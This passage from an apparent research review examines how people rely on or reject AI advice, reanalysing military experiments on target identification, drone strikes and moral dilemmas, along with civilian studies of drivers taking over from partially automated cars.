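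| AI is exciting | +79.5 | +61.6 |
| AI is dangerous | +36.2 | +16.2 |
| AI is sinister | −32.8 | +6.9 |
| AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans | −6.9 | +26.6 |

The cadets were more enthusiastic about AI than the public and more worried about its dangers, but they were less likely to see it as sinister or as more accurate than people. Overall trust in AI was almost the same in the two groups, at 0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the public, so most of the differences in the table would not have shown up in a single trust score.

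Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training explains the cadets' results, although the headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) credits it. The study did not randomly assign cadets to receive training or go without, and the cadets differed from the public in many other ways. The cadets averaged 77 percent in practice and the public 52 percent, so the cadets had better reason to stand by their first answers. The regression adjusts for this, but a score out of five is a crude measure of skill. The public sample came from nine countries and answered three years earlier, before chatbots were in everyday use. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap in time matters little because recognizing an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. This argument is reasonable for the identification task but weaker for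 the questions about AI.

The regression also gives little support to the idea that knowledge of AI protected the cadets from following wrong advice. They scored much higher than the public on AI background, but neither that score nor trust in AI predicted who would follow it. Perhaps general military training, skill, or taking the task more seriously made the difference. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", so the result may not carry over to serving troops.

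The paper also gives two conflicting sets of overall switching rates. In its summary tables, cadets switched in 14 percent of rounds with advice and the public in 23 percent, but the text gives 6.5 and 11.6 percent. Cadets switched roughly 60 percent as often as the public in both sets, so the comparison holds, but the actual rates are uncertain by a factor of about two.

### Why the aversion figure is unreliable

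Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent. They conclude that both groups showed far more algorithm aversion than automation bias, and that whatever helped the cadets resist wrong advice did not help them accept correct advice. The way the paper appears to have counted the rounds undermines both conclusions.

According to the paper, the analysis covers easier rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and an AI gave the advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, so there should have been about 236 × 5 × 4/9, or 524, easier rounds with AI advice. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the first answer in about half of these, or 262, regardless of the cadet's skill. The paper's percentages use a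 base of 516, about twice as many. For the public, the same calculation gives 1,560 rounds with AI advice and 780 contradictions, but the base is 1,592.

The bases therefore seem to include nearly every easier round with AI advice, whether or not the AI and the participant disagreed. The totals would also fit if the bases included only disagreements, but from all ten rounds, easy and hard. In that case, though, at least 44 percent of the cadets' first answers must have been wrong, compared with 23 percent in practice. That seems unlikely even allowing for the harder rounds, and the paper says it left the harder rounds out.

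Kahn and colleagues count people as following advice only if they change their answer to match it. If the count includes rounds in which the person and the AI already agreed, it treats every correct first answer in those rounds as a rejection of correct advice. A cadet who recognized every aircraft at first sight would then score about 50 percent for "aversion", the same as a cadet who always ignored the AI.

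The next table shows how much difference this could make if exactly half of the advice was right and first answers were as accurate as in practice.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in the count | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds with right advice | 258 | 796 |
| Answer unchanged (reported as aversion) | 229 | 718 |
| Of these, first answer already agreed with the advice | 199 | 414 |
| Of these, participant disagreed and rejected right advice | 30 | 304 |
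| Rejections as a share of disagreements with right advice | 51% (30 of 59) | 80% (304 of 382) |

On these assumptions, the cadets accepted right advice about half the time and the public only a fifth of the time. But small changes in the assumptions can remove this difference. If the public's first answers were right 65 percent of the time instead of 52, and chance gave the cadets 245 rounds of right advice instead of 258, both groups would have rejected about 72 percent of the right advice. The published counts are therefore not enough to establish whether the cadets were less averse than the public. They are also not enough to establish that aversion was more common than automation bias, since most of the apparent aversion may come from people whose first answers were right.

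The finding about wrong advice holds despite this problem. The count again seems to include people who already agreed with the AI, this time because they had made the same mistake. Members of the public probably made more of these mistakes, so they had fewer right answers to abandon, yet they abandoned them more often. Excluding the rounds in which people already agreed with the AI would probably widen the gap between the two groups.

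### Trainee officers and labelled video

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) gave 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy a task closer to deciding whether to shoot someone than identifying an aircraft from a still picture is. Each took the role of a gunner controlling a remote weapon from 500 metres away to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. They watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each, in which a stranger carrying a rifle, a handgun, a camera or a phone appeared near the colleagues. To shoot, they moved a crosshair with a mouse and clicked. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

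Some clips had correct text labels, some had incorrect ones, and some had none. The labels were like those of Athena AI, a commercial system that marks and names objects on a screen. The first 54 participants saw clear video. When the labels seemed to have no effect, the researchers suspected that the weapons were too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the video for another 27 participants.

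| Share of correct decisions | Correct label | No label | Incorrect label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear video (54 participants) | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Blurred video (27 participants) | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

None of the differences between labels was statistically significant, and in the blurred video the trainees did best with incorrect labels. (The paper attributes these figures to one of its two sets of clips, but they average to its totals for both sets.) *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a shorter article on the same experiments by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, suggests that optimists and pessimists about military AI may both be wrong to assume that soldiers will pay attention to it.

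The sample was too small to rule out an effect of incorrect labels. If the decisions are independent, the difference between correct and incorrect labels has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points in the clear video and 12 in the blurred video. Wrong advice misled the West Point cadets in about 8 percent of the rounds in which they received it, and this study could easily have missed an effect of that size among the Australian trainees. The result does make a very large effect unlikely, at least for people who have a good view and time to use it.

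The trainees also had good reasons to ignore the labels. The researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong, and about half were. Many trainees said they stopped trusting the AI after noticing its first mistake. Labels that are wrong so often give no reason to follow them, so this loss of trust is hardly algorithm aversion, although it resembles the loss of confidence that Dietvorst and colleagues found.

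Participants nearly always decided correctly in the clips with the handgun and the phone, which left little room for improvement. The camera was much harder, apparently because of its unusual shape. When the video was clear, the label was incorrect and the person wore military clothing, the chance of a correct decision in the researchers' model is 94 percent if the person held a rifle and 32 percent if the person held the camera. The trainees would therefore have shot the person with the camera about two times in three. This result is evidence against the claim by Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues that participants tended to hesitate before shooting.

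A correct label could have helped most in the camera clips. However, the model estimates the average effect of labels across each set of clips, so it could miss a benefit limited to the hardest clips.

The trainees' own accounts are less clear-cut than their decisions. In the blurred video, they said that correct labels had helped them in 37.7 percent of cases and that incorrect labels had hurt them in 45.2 percent. People may feel that a label influenced them when it merely agreed or disagreed with what they had already decided. The labels may also have improved some decisions and worsened others, but too few to show up in the totals. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the trainees saw the labels from the start, and nobody recorded what each would have decided without them.

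### Random advice in simulated drone strikes

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found far more deference. In its simulation of drone warfare, participants saw eight aerial photographs in succession, each for 0.65 seconds. A symbol on each marked the place as containing either enemies or civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile.

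Each person did this 12 times without learning whether an answer was right. The robot disagreed with them in half of the trials, at random. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

In the first experiment, 135 students worked with either a life-sized humanoid robot or a projection of it. They reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of the trials in which the robot disagreed. In the second, 423 American adults took part online and reversed theirs in 67.3 percent of such trials. When the robot agreed, people almost never changed their minds. A press release from the researchers' university, UC Merced's *Study* (2024), said that about two-thirds of people let the robot change their minds, but that figure is the share of disagreements in which people changed their minds, and the same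 person could do so in some disagreements and not others.

This deference made participants less accurate. The students' first answers were right 72.1 percent of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8 percent after the robot disagreed. Among online participants, accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent. Still, participants were more likely to give up a first answer if it was wrong. They also gave up "enemy" more readily than "ally", which suggests some reluctance to kill even in a simulation.

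Confidence partly explains which students deferred to the robot. On a scale from 0 to 100, those who deferred had rated their confidence in their first answer at 49 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept their answer. Those who deferred were no more confident afterwards, so they seem to have done so without being convinced. People who rated the robot as more intelligent also deferred more often.

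The robot's appearance made little difference. A physical robot was no more persuasive than a projected one. Online, people reversed their decisions in 67.9 percent of disagreements with an expressive humanoid and 65.1 percent of those with a plain machine that gave its opinion in a text box.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and in hindsight it was, since the advice was worthless. It is less clear whether the participants could have known that. The robot told them it could make mistakes, but it also said that its programming allowed it to process this kind of image. The online participants rated its ability at the task as 3.8 out of 5 and their own as 2.9. Someone who is unsure and believes a partner is better at the task should defer.

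The only clue to the AI's accuracy was how often it disagreed with participants. If a person is right 72 percent of the time, a partner who makes independent errors and disagrees half the time must be guessing. But participants would have needed to know their own accuracy to use this clue, and they received no feedback.

The study therefore shows how easily people defer when they are unsure, cannot look again and never find out who was right. Those conditions occur in war, but the memory task has little in common with identifying a target. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests with more realistic tasks and military participants.

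### An older finding about people who ignore advice

The opposite worry, that soldiers will ignore even a perfect AI, comes partly from an experiment about ordering food rather than identifying targets. In *I Can Do Better Than Your AI* (Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues, 2019), 529 online workers played a game in which three diners split the bill. In each round, each diner chooses between a cheap hot dog and an expensive lobster. Lobster is the better choice in any single round, but all three do better if everyone orders hot dogs. The other two diners were computer programs whose behaviour the player had to work out. An AI adviser called the Dining Guru recommended an order if the player moved the mouse over it.

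The adviser's error-free version chose the best order 78 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for the players. Yet players followed the adviser in only 33 percent of rounds. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *Most people overlook artificial intelligence despite flawless advice* (2019) reported that two-thirds of human decisions "disagreed with the AI".

That description is probably wrong. With two dishes to choose from, someone ordering at random would match the adviser half the time. A figure of 33 percent makes more sense if it counts rounds in which players never looked at the advice as rounds in which they did not follow it. It also averages results across several versions of the adviser, some of which the researchers made unreliable on purpose. The experiment is better evidence that people neglect optional advice than that they reject good advice after seeing it.

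Its most useful result is that self-confident players, those who claimed to know this kind of game well, followed the adviser less often than others and played worse. Yet they reported trusting the adviser more, which is another case of trust not matching reliance.

### Why the results differ

The results of these experiments differ less when the figures have the same base. Holbrook and colleagues count changes of answer as a share of disagreements, while Horowitz and Kahn count them as a share of all rounds with advice. In both experiments the adviser disagreed about half the time. If people in the aircraft task rarely changed an answer that the adviser had just confirmed, their overall switching rate of 23 percent means they changed their answers in about 45 percent of disagreements. The rates in the drone experiments, 58 and 67 percent, are still higher, but the gap is much smaller than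 it first appears. By the same reasoning, the West Point cadets changed their answers in between 12 and 27 percent of disagreements, depending on which of the paper's two switching rates is correct.

The remaining gap is consistent with differences in how much participants could check for themselves. The Australian trainees could watch the person on screen for up to 20 seconds, and participants in the easier aircraft rounds could compare the visible features with a guide. People deferred most in the drone task, where they could check least because the symbol had vanished and they had only a fading memory to compare with the robot's advice.

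| | Evidence the participant had | Could participants notice the AI's mistakes? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Horowitz and Kahn**, public | Picture seen for 7 or 10 seconds, partly hidden | Sometimes, in the easier rounds | Gave way in about 45% of disagreements |
| **Kahn and colleagues**, cadets | The same | Sometimes, and cadets were better at the task | Gave way in about 12 to 27% of disagreements |
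| **Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues**, trainee officers | Video in view throughout | Often | No detectable effect of labels |
| **Holbrook and colleagues**, students and online adults | Memory of a symbol seen for 0.65 seconds | No | Gave way in 58 to 67% of disagreements |

Being able to check advice also lets people discover that an adviser is unreliable. Both the Australian trainees and the drone participants heard in advance that the AI could be wrong. The trainees stopped trusting it after seeing it make mistakes, while the drone participants, who had no way to detect the robot's mistakes, kept deferring to it. A warning alone seems to reduce trust much less than seeing an error does, although no experiment here tested the two separately.

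How the advice was presented may also matter. In the aircraft and drone experiments, participants answered, saw the advice and were then asked again, which can suggest to people that they ought to reconsider. The Australian trainees made only one decision, with the label already in view, so nothing prompted them to reconsider.

The two military samples deferred least, but this may not be because military training protects people from automation bias. The Australian trainees also had the clearest evidence, and the cadets were the most skilled at their task. No study trained soldiers and civilians to the same level of skill and then gave them the same task at the same time. None of these participants were experienced operators. The stakes may matter too. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) describes experiments on approving strikes with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, whose aversion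 to the AI was strongest when the strike would do a lot of collateral damage.

In all of the target experiments, the AI was also hardly better than a coin toss. Researchers have good reason to do this, because it produces plenty of wrong advice to study, but it means that people who ignored the AI did well and that stubbornness looks the same as good judgement. Armed forces hope to field systems that are right far more often. If the software were right on 90 percent of aircraft, a cadet who was right on 77 percent and gave way in only a quarter of disagreements, picked at random, would identify fewer aircraft correctly than one who always deferred.

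## Experiments on approving strikes and on moral choices

Software that labels an aircraft hostile is either right or wrong. But two officers can agree on every fact about an enemy command post and still disagree, without either being mistaken, about whether destroying it is worth the lives of the civilians next door. Experiments on such decisions can therefore show whether an AI's advice changes what people choose, but rarely whether people trusted it too much or too little.

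### Trust without an agreed right answer

Under the laws of war, combatants who expect an attack on a military target to harm civilians must weigh that harm against the target's value. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues explain this rule, known as proportionality. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, points out that the rule forbids excessive harm but leaves broad discretion over what counts as excessive. The law also permits attacks on enemy forces without requiring them. An officer can therefore break the law by approving a strike, but usually not by refusing one. Refusing may still be a bad decision, for instance if it leaves friendly troops exposed, but the law gives no standard for judging whether the officer trusted the AI too little.

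*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels in which 36 cadets and officers acted as drone operators and decided whether to attack. Their decisions divided when values conflicted. They attacked in 95.8 percent of trials with enemies present and no risk to civilians or infrastructure, and in only 1.8 percent of trials in which there were no enemies or the risk outweighed the military benefit. When enemies were present, the potential for harm to civilians or infrastructure was high, and holding back would endanger allied troops, they attacked in 60.3 percent of trials. An experimenter can score decisions as right or wrong in the first two kinds of trial but not in the third, where an AI that always recommended attacking would contradict about 40 percent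 of the participants' decisions.

Parts of a strike decision do have a correct answer, such as whether a man in the building is a fighter and how many civilians are there. Researchers can also test for influence or inconsistency when nobody can say which decision was correct. They can check whether people treat the same information differently depending on who supplies it, or change their minds when none of the facts have changed.

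### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, compares reactions to intelligence from an AI and from people. The researchers built a close replica of a decision support system in military use for targeting, and used it in the two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel that Schneier describes. Their project plan, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes a survey in which participants assess simulated strikes using intelligence from either an AI or human analysts. The plan left open which source people would defer to more.

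Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than from AI, especially when they expected many civilian casualties or other heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky reports that giving participants more detailed information eliminated the gap, and that the study found no evidence of automation bias. According to the abstract, which Schneier reprints, explanatory features reduced the aversion to AI, a more cautious claim than Shereshevsky's. Neither account gives the size of the differences, so it is unclear how many strike approvals would depend on the source of the intelligence.

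A reader's comment under Schneier's article says the second experiment's scenarios showed three pieces of source data behind the recommendation. It also says that people who felt vengeful towards the adversary, were male or held conservative political views tended to approve more strikes, whatever the source of the recommendation. If that summary is accurate, the choice of operator may matter as well as the choice of system.

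### Aversion or caution

Shandler and colleagues interpret the lower approval of AI-backed strikes as algorithm aversion, but the same pattern could come from ordinary caution. Suppose an officer values destroying a genuine target at 10 and approves a strike only if its expected value exceeds the expected civilian harm, measured on the same scale. If the officer thinks human intelligence is right 90 percent of the time and the AI 80 percent, the expected value is 9 with a human report and 8 with an AI report. The officer would approve the strike with either report if the expected harm is 3, but only with the human report if it is 8.5.

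This officer has no special dislike of machines, yet treats the two sources differently only when civilian harm is high, which is mostly the pattern the experiments found. This would be algorithm aversion only if the evidence showed that the AI was more accurate than the officer believed. To separate aversion from caution, researchers would need to tell participants how accurate each source was, or ask how accurate they thought each was and check whether the gap remained among people who rated the two equally.

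The finding about automation bias is also narrower than it seems. A comparison with human analysts shows which source people prefer, but not whether they rely too much on either. If half of all the recommended strikes were unjustified, and participants approved 80 percent of those recommended by human analysts and 70 percent of those recommended by the AI, they would be relying too much on both while appearing averse to the AI. The results do count against the specific fear that officers will approve a strike without question because a computer recommended it, when they would have questioned a colleague.

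Neither the project plan nor Shereshevsky's account mentions participants making a judgement before they saw the intelligence. Without such a judgement, the results cannot show how often individual officers disagreed with the AI and then gave way.

The effect of added detail can also be interpreted in two ways. Participants who can see the evidence have less need to judge its source, so their decisions should depend less on whether a person or a machine assembled it. But detail can also make a recommendation more persuasive without helping people find its faults, as happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. Researchers could tell which is right by including cases in which the source data contradict the recommendation. If the detail helps people think, approval should fall in those cases.

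### What a survey can reproduce

A faithful copy of a screen is better than the stylized tasks in most other studies, and serving personnel are better participants than students. But survey participants know that researchers are watching and that no one will die, and they have no commander waiting for the next target. Press accounts describe officers in Gaza working under very different conditions and approving targets in as little as 20 seconds. The survey results do not refute those accounts, because people who are cautious about a few hypothetical strikes may stop being cautious after several hundred real ones.

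Volume also matters because officers can be averse to an AI's individual recommendations and still cause far more destruction with it. Shereshevsky contrasts a traditional process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI that produces 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. Suppose officers approved 90 percent of the targets that people proposed but, being wary of the machine, only 45 percent of the AI's. The traditional process would lead to 90 strikes a year and the AI to more than 8,000, if the force had enough weapons.

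Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that this could happen without anyone breaking the law. Armed forces have never attacked every target they lawfully could, partly because they could not find them all, and software removes that limit. As possible remedies, they discuss presuming that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. A fixed threshold would also give researchers a clearer way to identify mistakes, since an approval above it would count as one unless there was a good reason for it. But the threshold could encourage defenders to hide more of their forces among civilians, and the second remedy would still require officials to decide which targets have high value.

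### Cadets advised by a robot

*Robots in the moral loop* (2025) did record what people thought before they received advice. Its participants were 62 US military cadets, with an average age of 19, who worked with an adviser for three months during a course in military strategy. The adviser was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. In simulated command-and-control exercises, the adviser helped the cadets gather intelligence, check targets and analyse threats.

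The cadets then faced a fictional wartime dilemma with five options. They could save all the civilians by sacrificing all the soldiers, do the reverse, or choose one of three compromises. By design, sacrificing the civilians would cause the fewest deaths overall. After choosing, each cadet read a utilitarian recommendation from the adviser to minimize total deaths, counting every life equally. The cadets chose again. The same adviser then recommended minimizing civilian deaths, even though more soldiers would die, and the cadets made a final choice.

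After the utilitarian advice, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer: 20 of the 41 with a robot adviser and 10 of the 21 with a human one. On a scale from 1 (save all the civilians) to 5 (save all the soldiers), the median answer moved from 2 to 3. After the advice to protect civilians, 34 changed their answer, including 28 of the 30 who had changed it before. All 34 moved towards saving civilians, and the median returned to 2.

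The count of 30 includes every cadet who changed their answer, and the paper's test statistics imply that at least one of them moved away from a robot adviser's advice. But the total of 62 includes any cadets who had already chosen the option the adviser then recommended, and so had no reason to change. The share of disagreements in which cadets gave way may therefore have been higher than 48 percent.

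The paper reports that 14 of the 30 ended with an answer different from their first, and treats this as a lasting effect of advice. Its other figures suggest that the utilitarian advice had almost no lasting effect. Across the whole group, 19 cadets finished more protective of civilians than they had started, and only one finished less protective. The change that remained at the end was mainly the effect of the recommendation they had just read.

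In the target experiments, a participant could reasonably follow advice because it might contain information. The robot and human advisers supplied no new facts about the dilemma. They may have drawn attention to a sum that some cadets had not worked out, since one cadet explained a change by saying that the new option had the lowest total number of deaths. But the 28 who changed their answers twice did so when the adviser reversed its position, although the facts had stayed the same. We can see this as a sign of too much influence without knowing the right answer, but a person who finds a dilemma finely balanced might also change their answer each time someone raises a different consideration.

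Cadets explicitly said they were simply obeying in no more than 8 percent of responses. After the utilitarian advice, 49 percent gave reasons based on total deaths or the mission and 33 percent mentioned a duty to protect civilians. After the opposite advice, the figures were 22 and 57 percent. Some followed the advice only in part, including one cadet who stopped short of the full utilitarian option because killing only civilians "would make me a monster". Several cadets wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, yet the group advised by the robot changed its answers about as often as the group advised by the human.

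*Robots in the moral loop* concludes that a robot can influence moral choices as effectively as a person. But the groups were so small that the difference between the shares of cadets who changed their answers has a margin of error of about 26 percentage points, so either the robot or the person could have been considerably more persuasive. No group answered the dilemma three times without advice, which would have shown how much people shift merely because someone asks again. Every cadet had also spent three months with an adviser, so the study cannot show whether familiarity made the advice more persuasive. The direction of the changes does suggest that the advice had a real effect, or at least that cadets gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

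### Does advice weaken a sense of responsibility?

Some critics worry that people will behave worse when they can share the blame with a machine. Dobos and colleagues set out one version of this argument, known as moral buffering. A soldier who causes a disaster by acting on personal judgement may feel guilty for years. If a machine recommended the action, the soldier can partly blame the machine or the commanders who authorized its use. A soldier who expects less guilt has less reason to be careful, and may follow even doubtful advice from the machine for self-protection.

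Salatino and colleagues tested the part of this argument about feelings. Their participants made some decisions alone and others after seeing an AI recommendation. After each decision, they saw its outcome and rated how responsible they felt, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (fully). The average rating was 75.2 without the AI and 69.1 with it. Having 4 seconds to decide instead of 15 also lowered the average, from 73.3 to 70.8.

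The AI reduced felt responsibility by about 6 points on a 200-point scale, and participants still placed themselves near the "fully responsible" end. A somewhat lower rating may even be accurate, since a person who uses advice does not decide entirely alone. Salatino and colleagues report no effect of the AI or of time pressure on how often participants attacked, so there is no sign here that feeling less responsible made them more willing to use force. The researchers expected time pressure to make people rely more on the AI, but they do not report how often participants followed its recommendations.

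*Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, a civilian experiment about money, provides some evidence of a link with behaviour. Participants decided how much to transfer to another person and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it transferred significantly less, and those who held the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it. The study's explanation is that the AI made it morally easier to be selfish. Participants chose whether to use the AI, so those who already wanted to keep more money may simply have used it more. But people with a more generous disposition were more likely to involve it, which fits the idea that it eased guilt they would otherwise have felt.

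The Israeli results are harder to reconcile with moral buffering. If officers used AI to escape guilt, they should have found AI-backed strikes easier to approve, especially when many civilians would die, but they found them harder to approve. This does not rule out buffering, because a human intelligence officer can also take some of the blame, perhaps more convincingly than software can. A better test would compare officers who have an AI recommendation with officers who have the same intelligence but no recommendation.

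### Does reliance on AI erode moral skill?

In *The Future of Military Virtue*, Vallor (2013) argues that soldiers who rely on machines for years may lose the skill of judging when force is justified, or never develop it. Vallor calls this moral deskilling and thinks it could happen even if a human continues to supervise the machine. The argument rests on Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues by practising them, much as they acquire skills. A soldier learns when force is justified by repeatedly facing that question, at first under the guidance of someone who already judges well, and loses that practice if machines take it over.

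Vallor thinks the loss would matter beyond individual mistakes, because shared ideals such as courage, honour and compassion help distinguish soldiers from mercenaries and criminals. These ideals restrain how soldiers fight and help civilians accept soldiers when they come home. Dobos and colleagues add that soldiers will sooner or later face dilemmas for which the machine has no useful advice, both during and after their service.

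Vallor was writing mainly about autonomous weapons and cyber systems. *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (Ringquist and Thompson, 2026) applies the argument to decision support. Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at a US Army staff school, argue that an AI can erode commanders' judgement even if its recommendations are accurate and reduce bias, because repeatedly accepting an answer is itself a habit. They do not want officers to reject AI, and warn that someone who routinely ignores a useful tool may lack prudence.

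The argument assumes that people defer to the AI, but the Australian trainees, whose decisions showed no detectable effect of AI labels, were still exercising their own judgement. It also assumes that soldiers currently get the practice that AI would take away. Most make few decisions about lethal force outside training, and an army can keep training people without machines. A targeting system that proposes 50 strikes a day would give officers more of these decisions than before, though with less time for each.

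Vallor accepts that whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question, and notes that office computers freed many workers from filing and copying to do more demanding work. None of these experiments measured moral skill over time. The cadet study came closest. After three months with a robot or human adviser, and before receiving any advice on the dilemma, the two groups gave almost the same average answers to it. This is weak evidence against rapid harm from working with a robot, because the cadets had not answered the dilemma beforehand, the advisers had helped with military rather than moral tasks, and the answers recorded preferences rather than skill.

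In a proper test, researchers would randomly assign trainees to work with or without an AI for a year or more, then have all of them decide moral dilemmas unaided. Since the dilemmas would often have no correct answer, researchers could score whether trainees noticed the morally important facts, asked for missing information and judged similar cases consistently.

Such a test could still miss the problem if Hovd is right, in *Tools of war and virtue* (2023), that technology is more likely to cause deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by preventing individuals from developing good character. For example, an army might cut the number of legal advisers and planning staff who review each strike because software produces targets faster than they can check them. Every officer might judge as well as before, but fewer people would be in a position to object to a strike.

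## Experiments with drivers, doctors and other civilian users

Most participants in the military experiments worked with an AI they had never used before, on a task they did only once. Civilian researchers have followed drivers as they used the same system repeatedly, and have tested doctors on the work they do for a living.

### When the car's movement reveals the disagreement

A driver-assistance system acts without first giving the driver a recommendation to accept or reject, so the driver usually discovers a disagreement when the car moves the wrong way or fails to slow down, with seconds left to respond. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one driver recalls that everything was fine until the car almost drove into a building and they had to grab the wheel and brake. Another had slightly more warning because the car's display showed a passing train as a line of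 lorries before the car began to accelerate.

Researchers can measure how often drivers respond in time by using a simulator, where they choose when the car fails. Interviews can't show this because they collect memorable cases. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 45 people drove the same simulated city route five times over about two weeks. The car steered, braked and obeyed traffic lights. A camera system tracked the drivers' eyes and warned them if they looked away from the road for more than 5 seconds at a time, or for a total of 10 seconds in any 30.

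For 22 of the drivers, the car handled everything until late in the fifth and final drive. For the other 23, it reached its limits five times in every drive, for instance in heavy rain or at certain left turns, and gave them 4 seconds' notice to take over. About 19 minutes into the final drive, the car failed without warning for both groups. It did not slow down for a 10 km/h speed limit sign and kept going towards a construction barrier. At 30 km/h, a driver had 5.79 seconds between the sign and the barrier.

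| | No earlier limits (22 drivers) | Earlier limits (23 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervened before reaching the sign | 3 | 8 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or collided | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

The drivers who had experienced the car's limits reacted faster, and the difference was statistically significant. The difference in near misses, 36 versus 17 percent, adds little evidence because its margin of error is about 25 percentage points. Nkusi and colleagues also ran the two groups as separate studies, months apart, instead of assigning people at random. The second group already trusted the car less before its first drive, so experience of the limits cannot explain the whole difference in trust.

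Both groups looked away from the road about 20 percent of the time, so time spent looking away does not explain why one group was slower. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), an older test-track study, shows more directly that a driver can look at a danger and still not act. Participants supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and 21 of 76 drivers crashed into the object while looking at it. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but neither the reminders nor explicit instructions about the car's limits prevented the crashes.

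The researchers, who worked for Volvo Cars, conclude that the drivers did not understand that they needed to act. Some drivers may have thought it was safe to hit a rubbish bag, but nobody would think that about a car. Failing to act is an error of omission, which a switching rate would not capture.

### How long drivers take to resume control

Some cars have conditional automation, which lets the driver watch a video or read until the car signals them to take over. Researchers measure takeover time from that signal to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject. In the largest set of results it cites, the average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 98 metres in 2.72 seconds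 and 715 metres in 19.79.

Much of this variation comes from the situation. In one experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Drivers also take longer when they are given more time, so an average partly reflects how much time the researchers allowed. In most studies a few drivers take far longer than the rest, and a car designed for the average driver will not give them enough time. Asking drivers to take over much earlier does not fully solve the problem, because they may mistake an early request for a false alarm.

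Drivers have taken over faster in real cars than in simulators. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported. If those drivers were testing the cars and watching for faults, ordinary users would probably be slower.

All these figures measure time from a request to take over. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that with driver assistance, many interventions begin with the driver, so there is no request to time from. If a car ignores a barrier, the driver must notice the problem and decide that the car will not deal with it before the interval that most studies measure would begin.

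A driver who decides to overrule the car may still not manage it in time. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, 32 people drove a simulated car that braked hard for no reason. Pressing the accelerator would have cancelled the braking, but 25 of them failed to do so in time, although the researchers had given half of the group the same information as a real car's manual. When the system reached its limit in a bend, the drivers could again override it, but all 32 drifted into the oncoming lane.

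Drivers also tend not to intervene when the car is right. *Do you trust me?* describes drivers who spent a couple of hours on public roads in a car that seemed to drive itself, while a researcher secretly controlled it from the back seat. When it swerved to avoid a sudden hazard, most of them did not intervene. The researchers take this as a sign of trust, but they did not ask the drivers about it, and someone too surprised to move would have done the same.

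### How trust falls and recovers

A car can fail and then drive well again within minutes, so researchers can measure how trust changes. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, asked 40 people to rate their trust eight times during each of three 15-minute simulated motorway drives. The car had conditional automation, and the drivers could watch YouTube on a tablet.

The first drive took place in sunshine. In the second, it rained heavily, the car sometimes swerved slightly towards the lane marking, and the drivers believed that half their pay depended on how they drove. Average trust fell from 5.7 to 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 7. The drivers took control 3.3 times on average, up from 1.3, and the share of time they spent looking at the tablet fell from 42 to 27 percent. Ebinger and colleagues attribute these changes to higher risk, but the swerves also suggested that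 the car was steering badly, so the drivers may have been responding to its performance as much as to the danger.

In the third drive, the car twice swerved strongly into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell by about a third, whether the swerves came early or late in the drive. In the group whose car swerved early, trust then recovered fully, while attention to the road rose and then fell back to its starting level. Here trust and reliance fell and recovered together, unlike in several of the studies of advice.

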